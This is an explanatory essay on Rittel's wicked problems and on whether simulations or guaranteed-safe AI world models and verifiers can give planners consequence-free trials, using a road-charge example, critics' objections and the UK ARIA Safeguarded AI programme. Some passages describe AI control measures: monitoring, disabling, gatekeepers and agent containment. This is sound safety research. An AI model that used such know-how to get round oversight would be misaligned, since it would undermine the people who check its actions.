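# One-shot solutions to wicked problems and whether simulation can provide a consequence-free trial

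## What did Rittel mean by a one-shot operation?

A wicked problem is a planning problem that has no definitive statement, no final test for a solution and no agreed standard of success. Horst Rittel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the term in the 1960s. He had in mind social policy questions, such as where to put a freeway or what to do about street crime. He contrasted them with tame problems, such as chess puzzles and equations, which a person can state in full, solve, check and retry after a mistake. Rittel called every attempt at a wicked problem a one-shot operation because it changes people's lives and can't be undone, even if it fails.

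If Rittel is right, planners of social policy never get to practise. Computer simulation seems to offer a remedy, since a planner can try out a freeway in a model without demolishing any houses. Some AI safety researchers similarly propose checking an AI system's actions against a "world model", a description of what would follow from them, before letting the system act. Whether such trials could replace the practice runs that Rittel thought impossible depends on exactly what he ruled out, which was less than his more quotable lines suggest.

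### Wicked and tame problems

The term "wicked problem" reached print in *Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), a guest editorial in *Management Science* by a colleague of Rittel's. Churchman reported that Rittel, in a seminar, had suggested the term for social problems that are ill-formulated, full of confusing information and handled by many people with conflicting values. Rittel gave his own account in a 1971 lecture at Karlsruhe, printed as *On the Planning Crisis* (Rittel, 1972), which lists eleven properties of wicked problems. The better-known list of ten comes from *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1972), a working paper he wrote with his Berkeley colleague Melvin Webber, which *Policy Sciences* published in 1973.

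Both texts attack the "systems approach", a way of planning that had worked well for space missions and weapons and that its practitioners were now offering to cities, hospitals and prisons. In its textbooks, the planner first understands the problem, then gathers and analyses information, generates solutions, picks the best and implements it. The last three steps, which matter most here, are to test the solution, modify it if necessary and learn for the next time. Rittel thought that for wicked problems this sequence broke down at the start as well as at the end.

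Nobody can write out a wicked problem in full at the start. Rittel's example is a company deciding whether to introduce a new product. If someone wrote the question down and shut a knowledgeable person in a room with it, that person would soon need to ask which markets the company has in mind and what will happen to the existing production lines. If the plan then called for five new machines, someone would have to find out whether the third-floor ceilings could carry them, which nobody would have thought to ask before choosing the machines. To supply every relevant fact in advance, the person setting the problem would have to think through every solution, and would then have no reason to hand the problem over. Anyone who builds a model of the problem must likewise decide what to include, such as the strength of the ceilings, before knowing which questions the plan will raise.

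Solutions to wicked problems are also hard to test. One chemist can check whether another's formula for a compound is right, but a plan for a city is only good or bad, to varying degrees and for different people, and no one has the authority to settle the matter. The evidence is also never complete, because a plan keeps having consequences over a practically unlimited time. Rittel and Webber point out that later harms may outweigh everything the plan has achieved so far, in which case it would have been better never to have carried it out.

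Experience with other cases helps less than one would hope, because each wicked problem is "essentially unique". Rittel and Webber mean that however many similarities an old problem and a new one share, one further difference may always matter more than all of them. They distinguish this from the trivial sense in which any two things differ in some respect. For example, a city much like San Francisco could still go wrong by copying San Francisco's subway if its commuters have different habits.

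On the philosopher Karl Popper's account, science advances when scientists propose hypotheses for others to refute, and they do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails. Planners, by contrast, are liable for what they set in motion because other people have to live with the results. This is what Rittel and Webber mean when they write that the planner "has no right to be wrong".

### The one-shot claim

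In the Karlsruhe lecture, Rittel says that a company cannot set up a factory, see how it works, then demolish and rebuild it until it works. He concludes that wicked problems allow no trial and error and no experimentation. Rittel and Webber give the example of a freeway, saying that a city cannot build one to see how it performs and then easily correct it. They add that the effects of a school's experimental curriculum will follow its pupils into their adult lives. They contrast these cases with a lost chess game, which seldom matters to anyone except the players.

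The phrase combines several claims. Planners cannot undo the effects of a project. The city may tear the freeway down, but the families who lived in its path have gone elsewhere, and so has the money. The effects are also long-lived, and Rittel and Webber speak of their half-lives. The situation never recurs, since a second attempt would take place in a city already changed by the first freeway. Correcting a mistake also takes another plan, which brings a new set of wicked problems with the same difficulties.

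Irreversibility and a lack of precedent do not always go together. A surgeon cannot take back an operation, but surgeons perform the same operation on thousands of patients and learn from the early ones. A town that retimes its traffic lights may face a situation that no other town has quite faced, but it can easily change the lights back. The one-shot claim is strongest where a decision is both irreversible and without close precedent. Rittel and Webber write that every trial counts whenever actions are effectively irreversible and their consequences last. Some policies will not meet that condition, and critics who believe in trial and error can point to them. Rittel and Webber thought that most large public works and virtually all public-service programmes did meet it.

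Simulation handles irreversibility and long delays much better than it handles the uniqueness of each situation. A planner who runs the freeway in a model can simulate thirty years in an afternoon and delete a bad result, with nothing to undo in the real city. Modellers can restart their model city as often as they like, but they built it from what they knew about the real one and others like it, and the next decision may depend on a feature they didn't know about.

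### Rehearsal in imagination

In the passage about the factory, Rittel still grants that one can anticipate or simulate consequences "to a certain extent", enough to get an idea whether a response is a good one. Elsewhere in the lecture he says that wicked problems cannot be simulated in a laboratory, but there he is discussing research on problem solving, where researchers stick to puzzles because puzzles are easy to control.

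Fifteen years later he put rehearsal at the centre of his account of planning. In *The Reasoning of Designers*, Rittel (1988) wrote that design takes place "in the world of imagination", where people manipulate ideas to prepare for the real intervention. He used the word "design" broadly enough to include tax laws and shopping lists. Designers use models as "means of vicarious perception and manipulation", and these may be sketches, cardboard, diagrams, mathematics or talk. A computer simulation would be another such model, though a powerful one.

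Designers hope to catch failure in this way, and Rittel distinguished two types. Either the plan does not achieve its purpose, or it has unforeseen and unwanted side effects and after-effects. He thought fear of unforeseen effects was the main thing that spoils the fun of designing. A designer who is unsure about a measure will therefore ask whether it will work, whether the conditions it needs will be in place, and what else it will do. Simulation can clearly help with all three questions. The designer will also ask whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages, and there a simulation can supply figures, but somebody still has to weigh them. Rittel held that all such deliberation ends in a judgement ("Good enough!") that the reasons support but never fully determine.

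Rittel and Webber also considered simulation on a much larger scale. They wrote that many people now pictured an ideal planning system, a continuous process of government that would search out goals, identify problems, forecast, invent strategies, simulate sets of actions and their consequences, evaluate the results, monitor the public, and feed the information back to correct errors. (The journal version has "stimulating" where the working paper has "simulating", evidently a misprint, since the same sentence later mentions the system's "simulation and decision channels".) They called this system unattainable and doubted that it was even desirable. They argued that theory was too weak for decent forecasting, that human intelligence was not up to the task, and that a public with many conflicting aims could not pursue a single one.

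Half a century later, Levine, who teaches public policy, quotes the passage in his blog post *can AI solve “wicked problems”?* and remarks that many people now imagine AI works this way, or soon will. He wonders whether a very large language model could overcome the lack of knowledge by modelling a wide swath of society. But he separates that difficulty from two others, which are that wicked problems involve moral choices and that somebody must have the standing to make them. The distinction fits the obstacles that Rittel and Webber listed. Better machines might remedy weak theory and limited intelligence, but they would not remedy conflict over aims, or at least not in the same way, because residents and commuters would still want different things even with a perfect forecast of what a freeway will do.

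### The cost of looking ahead

Rittel had another objection, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate rehearsal. He defined rational behaviour modestly, as trying to anticipate the consequences of an action one is considering. But anticipating consequences takes time, labour and money, so it has consequences of its own, which a person trying to be rational should trace first. Tracing those has further consequences, and so on. Each step raises a more fundamental question than the one before, so there is no way to begin, because "one should always start a step earlier."

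Suppose that the planner begins anyway. There is then no logical place to stop, because every consequence has consequences, and planners in fact stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Looking further ahead does not help much either. Uncertainty grows along the chain until the planner can no longer tell which of the many possible endings a given action would bring about, and so learns nothing about what to do now. (Rittel added that a complete model would have to contain itself, since the model too affects what happens.)

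Philosophers still work on the first of these puzzles in the study of bounded rationality, which asks how agents with limited time and brainpower ought to decide. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, reviews two answers. One weakens the demands of rationality, and the other judges an action by the quality of the deliberation that produced it. On either view, presumably, a planner may start a simulation without first proving that it is worth running.

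The paradox is a smaller problem in practice than in theory. A traffic model costs some salaries and computer time, while a freeway can destroy a neighbourhood, so a planner can see that the model is worth trying without an infinite chain of reasoning. The argument does show that "consequence-free" can only mean having much smaller consequences than the real thing. The town goes on living with its traffic while the planners rerun their model, and in an epidemic people may die during the wait. Rittel still thought planners were obliged to be rational, even though it was impossible, and he recommended moderate optimism.

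### Simulations and world models

Philosophers of science disagree about what counts as a simulation. In the narrowest sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), it is a program that works out, step by step, the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. A broader sense also includes choosing the model, programming it, interpreting the output and justifying the conclusions. An older, simpler definition is that a simulation imitates one process by another, which would include Rittel's cardboard as long as something in it moved. The broad sense is the useful one for discussing practice runs, because the program produces only numbers and a planner wants conclusions about a city.

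Some simulations use equations that govern a whole system, as in weather forecasting. Others, more common in social science, give each simulated person or household a few rules and let them interact. The economist Thomas Schelling did this in 1971 with squares of two colours on a chessboard, each with a preference about its neighbours. Even mild preferences for similar neighbours produced a fully segregated board, an effect that nobody had written into the rules.

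A world model is a description, written by people or learned from data, of what would follow from a given action. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the term for a mathematical description of how an AI system affects the outside world. They require it to handle uncertainty that people can express as probabilities and also uncertainty that they cannot. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models, give the idea a more detailed form. The model first condenses the history of observations and actions so far, $h_t$, into an internal state:

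$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$$

It then assigns probabilities to what comes next if the agent takes action $a_t$:

$$p_\theta(z', o', r, c, d \mid z_t, a_t)$$

Here $z'$ is the next internal state, $o'$ the next observation, $r$ a reward, $c$ a safety cost, $d$ a signal that some event has happened or the episode has ended, and $\theta$ the numbers the model learned in training. Many of the systems in the survey control robots or cars, but the same form would fit a freeway. The state would be an estimate of where people live and how they travel, the action "open the northern route", and the safety cost perhaps a count of accidents. The planner can predict as many steps ahead as they like by feeding each predicted state back into the model with the next action in the plan. A simulated trial means running a plan this way in a model of the world instead of in the world itself.

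A simulator and a world model are closely related, and one program may be both. Wang and colleagues call a simulator an executable mechanism for getting from one state to the next, which may come from physical equations, hand-written rules or data. A world model can be less complete, predicting only a compressed summary of the situation. How good that summary is depends on what someone wants to know. For example, a model that predicts rewards can treat two histories as the same even though they differ in the one fact that determines whether an action is safe.

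### Conditions for a useful trial

For a simulated trial to give planners the practice that Rittel said they lacked, four things have to be true of it:

1. The trial leaves the world as it was.
2. What happens in the trial would also happen in the world, at least in the respects that matter to the decision.
3. The planner can run it again from the same starting point, with the same plan or another one.
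4. Somebody can judge whether the outcome is good.

A chess player who works through a line of moves in their head meets all of these conditions. The pieces on the board stay where they are, the imagined moves follow the same rules as real ones, the player can go back and try another move, and checkmate is clearly defined. This is a large part of why chess is a tame problem.

Simulating a freeway also leaves the world unchanged, apart from the cost and delay already mentioned, as long as nobody outside the planning office changes their behaviour on hearing the results. Computers can easily repeat the simulation. The same algorithm can give different results in another programming language or on another machine, but engineers know how to check for this.

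Applying the results to the world is much harder, and being a simulation doesn't guarantee that they will apply. The philosopher Paul Humphreys did include correct representation in his definition, but Ramón Alvarado's more recent definition treats a simulation as an instrument, which can fail at its job and still be a simulation. Churchman saw in 1967 that people might easily overlook such a failure. He wrote that management scientists carve off a manageable piece of a wicked problem, solve it, and leave the rest to the manager. Even if they are completely honest about this, the large computer program and the expensive months of data collection give the impression that they have tamed most of the problem.

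A simulation has to stop at some date, so its outcome can't be judged on all the waves of consequences that Rittel and Webber described, which have no fixed end. The people who read the results will also disagree about them, just as they would have disagreed about the freeway. Rittel told his audience in Karlsruhe that a computer might well help planners to generate ideas but could do nothing to help reduce them to one, which was a matter of judgement.

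## What does guaranteed-safe AI's world model add to a simulation?

A planner who runs a traffic model a thousand times may still miss a rare disaster. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for checking every outcome that a model allows before an AI system acts. The check yields a proof that the action is acceptable, or at least a limit on the probability that it isn't. For a planner with only one attempt, this would be a better trial than any number of sample runs, as long as the model allows for everything that could really happen, which is hard to ensure when the model includes people.

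### From proposal to proof

Suppose a city wants an AI system to design a charge for driving into the centre at peak times, and the charge must cut peak traffic by at least 10%. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the AI first proposes a scheme, such as £8 between 7 and 10 a.m., which does not yet take effect. The AI may be a black box, because the later steps can check the proposal without anyone knowing how the AI arrived at it.

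The second component is the world model, which gives the possible consequences of the scheme. Without it, the city could check properties of the scheme itself, such as its highest price, but not its effects on traffic. The third is a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The framework uses "safety" broadly, for any important requirement, so the specification here is that peak traffic falls by at least 10%. The last is a verifier, which tries to establish that the scheme meets the specification relative to the world model. If it succeeds, the city can adopt the scheme and publish the proof with it. Otherwise, the AI has to propose something else.

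Let $M(a)$ be the set of futures that the model allows if the city adopts scheme $a$, and let $\varphi(\omega)$ mean that the future $\omega$ meets the specification. The strongest result a verifier can give is a proof that

$$\varphi(\omega) \text{ holds for every } \omega \in M(a).$$

A simulation instead draws some futures $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_n$ from the model and checks each one. If a thousand independent runs contain no failure, the planner can be about 95% confident that the failure rate in the model is below 0.3% (in general, below roughly $3/n$ after $n$ runs without a failure). This is often good enough, but it doesn't show that failure is impossible, even in the model. A proof does show this, and can cover infinitely many futures, much as a proof about triangles covers triangles that nobody has drawn.

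Where no such proof exists, the verifier may still be able to show that the probability of breaking the specification is below some figure. A weaker guarantee is an estimate that approaches the true limit with more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Testing under randomly varied conditions, which is roughly what a planner does with a simulation, is Level 3, and automated searches for failures rank higher. Only the top three levels provide the strong guarantees they want, because at those levels the verifier can either measure how much it has left unchecked or prove a limit.

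Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI distrust testing because its results hold only under the conditions of the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably low, but other drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. A proof would have the same weakness if its world model contained only polite drivers, so it would be better than the test only if somebody had thought to include aggressive ones.

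The framework's definition accordingly requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of including too much. Rittel argued that nobody can do this for a wicked problem. If the modellers had left out the third-floor ceilings in his example, a verifier could check every case in the model without finding one in which a ceiling gives way. The limit to effects "relevant to the specification" does reduce what must be modelled, since a city that has specified only a fall in traffic need not model the charge's effect on church attendance. But the city's proof then doesn't cover church attendance or any other side effect left out of the specification.

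### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it could be built. The right-hand column below applies their levels to the road charge.

| Level | World model | For a road charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the AI's training data and design | An AI recommends a price and the city trusts it |
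| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that has learned to predict traffic from past counts |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature | A system that weighs many theories of why people drive, including those of transport researchers |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, which human experts have fully audited | A travel model that economists and engineers have checked line by line |
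| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Perhaps the cameras and barriers, but not the drivers |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in all possible worlds | "The software never bills a car more than the daily maximum" |

Neither the bottom level nor the top uses a world model, because at Level 0 nobody has stated what the world is like and at Level 5 what the world is like makes no difference. The billing rule in the table can reach Level 5 because it concerns only what the program does with its inputs, but a rule about how much traffic there will be cannot reach it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that this degree of rigour is not available for social phenomena.

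Level 4 is out of reach too. Drivers obey the laws of physics, but nobody can use those laws to predict whether a nurse will take the bus. Even a perfect physical theory would need facts that it doesn't supply. The paper's example is whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which depends on what human cells are like as well as on physics. For a road charge, these facts would include where people work and when schools open.

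A social policy could therefore reach Level 3 at best. Planners already build causal models of travel and epidemics by hand, and experts can audit them. (The paper places hand-built models, including epidemic simulators, at Level 4 or 5, but epidemic simulators fit its description of Level 3 better, since nobody has derived one from physics.) Auditors can catch a wrong unit or an implausible assumption, but they can't settle a question on which they are ignorant or divided, and experts disagree more about how commuters behave than about how aircraft wings do.

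Where the system is too complicated to model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to write the model as a readable program or learn it from data. They warn that many learned models make confident but wrong predictions in novel situations, and a charge the city has never levied is one. In theory, one can guard against this by considering many rival theories $T$ and weighting each by its probability given the data, $P(T \mid D)$. Exact calculation is usually infeasible, so they hope to use approximations that improve with more computing power.

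Designers can also mix levels, using a rigorous model for the cameras and a looser one for the public. The city should then be careful about which guarantee it advertises. Proving that the cameras read every number plate correctly may be useful, but the claim that traffic will fall still depends on the looser model.

### Drivers who may do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that many world models will have to include people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable, and remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They therefore propose a nondeterministic model, in which the modeller lists the things each person might do without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier must then show that the plan meets its specification for every combination of these actions.

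This idea is attractive because a planner can allow for people without understanding them. An engineer can design a footbridge to hold as many people as can physically stand on it without knowing why they came. A simulation can't handle a set of possible behaviours as simply, because it has to sample each person's behaviour, which brings in the probabilities the modeller was trying to avoid.

For the road charge, let $N$ be the number of cars that now enter the centre at peak times, say 100,000. Let $s$ be the share of those drivers who stop driving at peak times once the charge begins, and let $g$ be the number of new peak-time drivers as a share of $N$. Peak traffic under the charge is then

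$$(1 - s + g)\,N,$$

and the specification requires this to be no more than $0.9N$, or 90,000 cars.

Suppose first that drivers may do anything. They may then pay the charge and keep driving as before, in which case $s = 0$ and traffic does not fall. This outcome violates the specification, so no proof exists. A faster computer or a better verifier would not help, because the claim that the charge cuts traffic by 10% is false in this model.

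To get a proof, the city has to assume that some behaviour won't happen. Suppose it assumes that at least 15% of drivers will stop driving at peak times and nobody new will start. Traffic is then at most $0.85N$, or 85,000 cars, and the proof succeeds with a margin. But the 15% is an untested claim about people, and the proof doesn't show that it is true. If only 8% stop, traffic falls by 8% and the charge fails, even though the proof contains no mistake.

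The assumption that nobody new will start driving into the centre is also doubtful. Some people who avoided it because of the jams may decide that an emptier road is worth £8. If the model allows newcomers to add up to 6% of the old traffic, the verifier will find a possible future with 91,000 cars and the proof will fail. This is an advantage over a simulation with a fixed number of drivers, which would never have shown the problem, but the verifier can find it only if somebody has included newcomers in the model.

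Probabilities would not remove the difficulty, because a probabilistic guarantee is only as reliable as the judgement behind it. For example, if the city thinks there is a 90% chance that at least 15% will stop, and is sure that nobody new will start, it can guarantee success with a probability of at least 90%.

The example is so small that its proof is almost trivial, and the resulting condition, $s - g \geq 0.1$, only restates the specification. The proof would be less trivial for a model with hundreds of junctions, several bus routes and prices that change by the hour. The verifier might show, for instance, that no junction can become blocked if at most a fifth of drivers change their route, which nobody could see by looking at the map. The planner would then know which fact about drivers to investigate, and how far it could differ from expectations before the plan failed.

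Simulations rest on assumptions about people too, but these are easier to overlook. A modeller might set drivers' sensitivity to price at a value that makes 15% of them stay away, run the program, and report that the charge will cut traffic by 15%. The 15% then looks like a finding, although the modeller assumed it. Many modellers disclose such assumptions and try other values. A proof has to include the assumption among its premises, though readers may give a premise in a long formal document no more attention than a parameter in a long program.

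Engineers who use formal verification often design a system from the start so that they can prove things about it. A city could do something similar by putting barriers on every road into the centre and issuing only 90,000 peak-time permits. Traffic would then meet the target whatever drivers wanted, provided that the barriers worked and nobody forged a permit. The proof would need almost no assumptions about people's choices because the scheme would remove most of those choices. An AI system that looks for schemes with provable effects will tend to favour those that control people over those that persuade them, unless the specification also gives weight to people's freedom or to the nurse who can no longer drive to an early shift.

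### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complicated or chaotic to model accurately enough, even in principle. They reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee, and they offer a simple formula for errors that build up at each step. They also point out that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that very reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can do that, the world must be predictable enough to plan in, and therefore to model. Finally, they say the objection would count against every approach to safety, since all of them rest on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit.

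The first reply works where someone can measure how often a model is wrong, as weather forecasters can by comparing thousands of past forecasts with what happened. A city with one road charge and no close precedent has no such record, so it must guess how wrong its model is as well as how its drivers will behave. If it guesses very cautiously, it must again allow for drivers doing anything, and then it can prove nothing.

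Even if a powerful AI can predict events, that does not give people the model they need either. The AI may need only one plan that works, and it can change course as events unfold, while a guarantee has to be established in advance and hold in every case. The AI's knowledge may also take a form that nobody can audit, which is the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Dalrymple and colleagues expect in modelling human behaviour. This reply also concerns AI systems that are dangerous because they plan so well, and a badly chosen road charge can do harm without such planning.

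Their last reply is correct, since the city would be relying on some belief about drivers even if it never wrote that belief down. But some actions rely on weaker beliefs than others. If the city can switch the charge off after a month, it only needs to believe that a month of failure would be tolerable, which is much easier to defend than a forecast of what drivers will do.

The framework allows for such corrections. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring an AI system while it operates and disabling it if there are signs that the world model is wrong. A trustworthy backup would then take over, since some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't just be switched off. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop. These safeguards would suit a road charge well, but not a new freeway, because planners have no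 safe state to return to once the houses are gone. For Rittel's one-shot operations, the guarantee has to be right at the start, so safety depends almost entirely on the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade. That theory applies to steel everywhere. Planners have no equally dependable theory of commuters, who, unlike steel, can change their behavior when they learn about a new bridge.

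### The critics

The software engineer Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed case against relying on such proofs in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He points out that mathematicians prove things about symbols. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that flaws in the program itself would not make it fail, but it did not guarantee a safe landing. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that one analysis attributes only around 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

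He then asks how much of the world one would have to model to rule out the harms people fear from AI. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Even with the right equations, one would need initial measurements of the body, and a Google project that mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Proving that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone looks harder still, because nobody knows in advance whose minds to model.

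A reader's comment on the essay objected that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. The objection is partly right. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of pathogens but no simulated bodies. Their definition also accepts a limit on the probability of harm, whereas Dickson often writes as if they needed to guarantee a failure rate of zero. But they also describe an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, and Dickson reasonably asks how anyone could know this.

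Refusing anything doubtful can also provide safety without a precise model. A laboratory can turn away every sequence that resembles a known pathogen and disappoint only a few customers. This is harder in social policy, where refusing a plan also harms people. A city that rejects every scheme it cannot prove safe keeps its congestion, which nobody has proved safe either.

Dickson's last objection is that people have to know whether a proof applies to the actual system. A buyer with a flawless proof about a DNA synthesiser cannot easily tell whether their machine matches the one in the proof, down to its transistors. Similarly, a proof about a road charge would describe certain hours, exemptions and fines, but a council may grant more exemptions the week before the charge starts.

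In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes the same complaint. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks the framework only replaces the problem of showing that an AI is safe with the problem of showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also argues that nobody can reason formally about billions of model weights, but that objection is weaker here because the framework allows a verifier to check an AI's proposals instead of its weights.

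Moving a problem can still be worthwhile. It can turn the vague question "Will this charge work?" into "Will at least 15% of peak drivers stop, and how many will take their place?", which a city can begin to investigate. The danger, which Churchman saw in management science, is that people will mistake the tidy part of the problem for the whole.

### Where the British programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched and first directed. Nora Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the original aim was to show that AI could bring economic benefits under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded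 AI* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the intended uses.

The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had been about to award £18 million to a team to develop the specialised machine learning the programme needed. Dalrymple now thought that general-purpose AI would soon acquire many of these abilities anyway, and that he would probably have turned down all the applicants. ARIA cancelled the award and put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dickson had predicted that AI would help much more with proofs than with models of the world. A better AI could compare more theories of how people travel, but settling the 15% would require knowing what drivers do after the charge begins.

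ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications, though projects already under way will run to completion. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. It says rapid progress has since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director. She adds in her thesis that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Neither she nor ARIA says that the agency tried to model energy networks or clinical trials and found it impossible, so the change of direction is weak evidence for the critics.

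The programme, due to end in late 2027, now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA has since announced eight projects that share £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It still accepts applications on a rolling basis and reviews them quarterly. Teams can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and the cut-off for the autumn batch was October 31, 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing.

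Cybersecurity suits the method because a program is already a set of symbols, so the model can match it almost exactly. The ARIA (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals promises proof that a system will stay within its specification, which eliminates whole classes of attack. But ARIA also asks teams to state which attackers and conditions they assume, and a separate team will try to break into every system they verify, so the agency evidently expects some of the assumptions to be wrong.

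Ammann still hopes to extend the work to epidemiology, climate and the economy. Her goal there is more modest, "not certified autonomy" but models that people can more easily combine, audit and use in decisions. Because the causes are uncertain, she writes, verifiers may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. A city could use such a check to confirm that its traffic, housing and bus models all assume the same number of commuters. But all three models could pass and still assume that 15% of drivers will give up peak-time driving when only 8% will.

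## How does model error spoil a simulated trial?

Even if the city is right about its drivers, its model may be wrong about other things, such as how fast a road surface wears out or where the wind carries exhaust fumes. An error too small to notice in the first simulated month can ruin the forecast for the twentieth year. The damage also depends on how planners use the model, because when they search it for the best plan, they tend to find plans whose benefits it overestimates.

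### Errors that build up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors on a guarantee. Suppose a verifier has proved that a plan meets its specification for $n$ steps in the world model, and that at each step the model has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong. The plan should then meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

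If $\epsilon$ is 1% and the plan has 100 steps, this comes to $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The real chance may be higher, since a plan can succeed even if the model was wrong about something, but the proof doesn't justify more confidence than that.

A freeway simulated month by month for 20 years takes 240 steps. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, $\epsilon$ must be about 0.02%, or one wrong month in roughly 4,700. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that rate for a freeway that hasn't been built. A run of $n$ trials without a failure puts the failure rate below roughly $3/n$, so a planner would need about 14,000 correct monthly predictions in a row, which would take nearly 1,200 years. Records from a hundred other cities would reduce that to 12 years, but only if their freeways resembled this one in every respect that matters, and Rittel thought planners could never be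 sure of that.

The formula also assumes that the risk of error stays below $\epsilon$ at every step, regardless of how the earlier steps went. In practice, an error often has no effect until conditions change. A model that ignores frost damage may be right through five mild winters and wrong from the first hard one onwards, so its early accuracy is weak evidence that it will stay accurate. A model may also be right throughout or wrong throughout, in which case the number of steps doesn't matter and the planner needs only the probability that the model is wrong.

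The "simulation lemma" limits how far off a forecast can be. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards how to act, and goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Suppose the freeway earns between 0 and 1 points each month, depending on how well things are going in the city. Let $\delta$ be the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any event in the coming month, given the city's present state. For example, if the model puts a probability at 30% and the truth is 30.1%, it is off by 0.1 percentage points.

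The model starts from the correct state, so its probabilities for the first month's state contain no error. A month later they may be off by $\delta$. The next month's forecast starts from these slightly wrong probabilities and adds an error of its own, so after $t$ months they may be off by as much as $t\delta$. Because the points for a month lie between 0 and 1, the expected points for that month are also off by at most $t\delta$. Adding up all $H$ months gives

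$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\delta \;=\; \delta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2},$$

where $V$ is the true expected total and $\hat V$ the model's. The limit grows with the square of the horizon because a longer plan has more months and the average month lies further from the start. With a $\delta$ of 0.1%, the total may be off by about 7 points out of 120 after ten years, and by about 29 out of 240 after twenty. Doubling the horizon quadruples the possible error.

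This simple version overstates the possible error over long periods. With a $\delta$ of 1%, it allows an error of 287 points in a total that can't exceed 240. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) corrects this by using the fact that a model can't misplace more than all of its probability. It replaces $t\delta$ with $1-(1-\delta)^t$, which contains the same expression as the formula for guarantees, and the limit falls to 149 points. The limit therefore grows roughly with the square of the trial's length while the accumulated error is small, and more slowly after that.

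Lobel and Parr also show that the error can reach their limit. In their example, the world stays in a good state forever, while the model gives it a small chance at each step of falling into a permanent bad state. A model of the freeway would make this kind of mistake if it gave a shopping street a 0.1% chance each month of closing for good when the street was in no danger. The opposite mistake, missing a real danger of permanent closure, reduces accuracy just as much and is worse for the shopkeepers. Where effects wear off, as with construction noise, errors about them wear off too, and the forecast may be far more accurate than the lemma guarantees, but the effects of Rittel's one-shot operations last.

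Model error is a smaller risk for a planner who cares only about the final outcome, such as how clean the air is in year 20. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that the error then grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, apart from any mistake in scoring the outcome. For running totals, AI researchers tend to avoid the problem by not simulating far ahead. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the quadratic growth is why some studies simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model. The city could use only 20 steps by simulating a whole year in each, but the error at each step would probably be larger.

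### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

Suppose the city models air pollution along the freeway without knowing exactly how much soot is in the air today (an uncertain starting condition) or how much an average lorry emits (an uncertain parameter). Planners can deal with both by running the model many times with different values and reporting the range of results. But if a nearby hill traps cold air in winter and the model leaves out the hill, it has a structural error, a mistake in the model's form. Planners might still find a figure for lorry emissions that makes the model fit last year's measurements, but that figure would be wrong and would mislead the city about other years.

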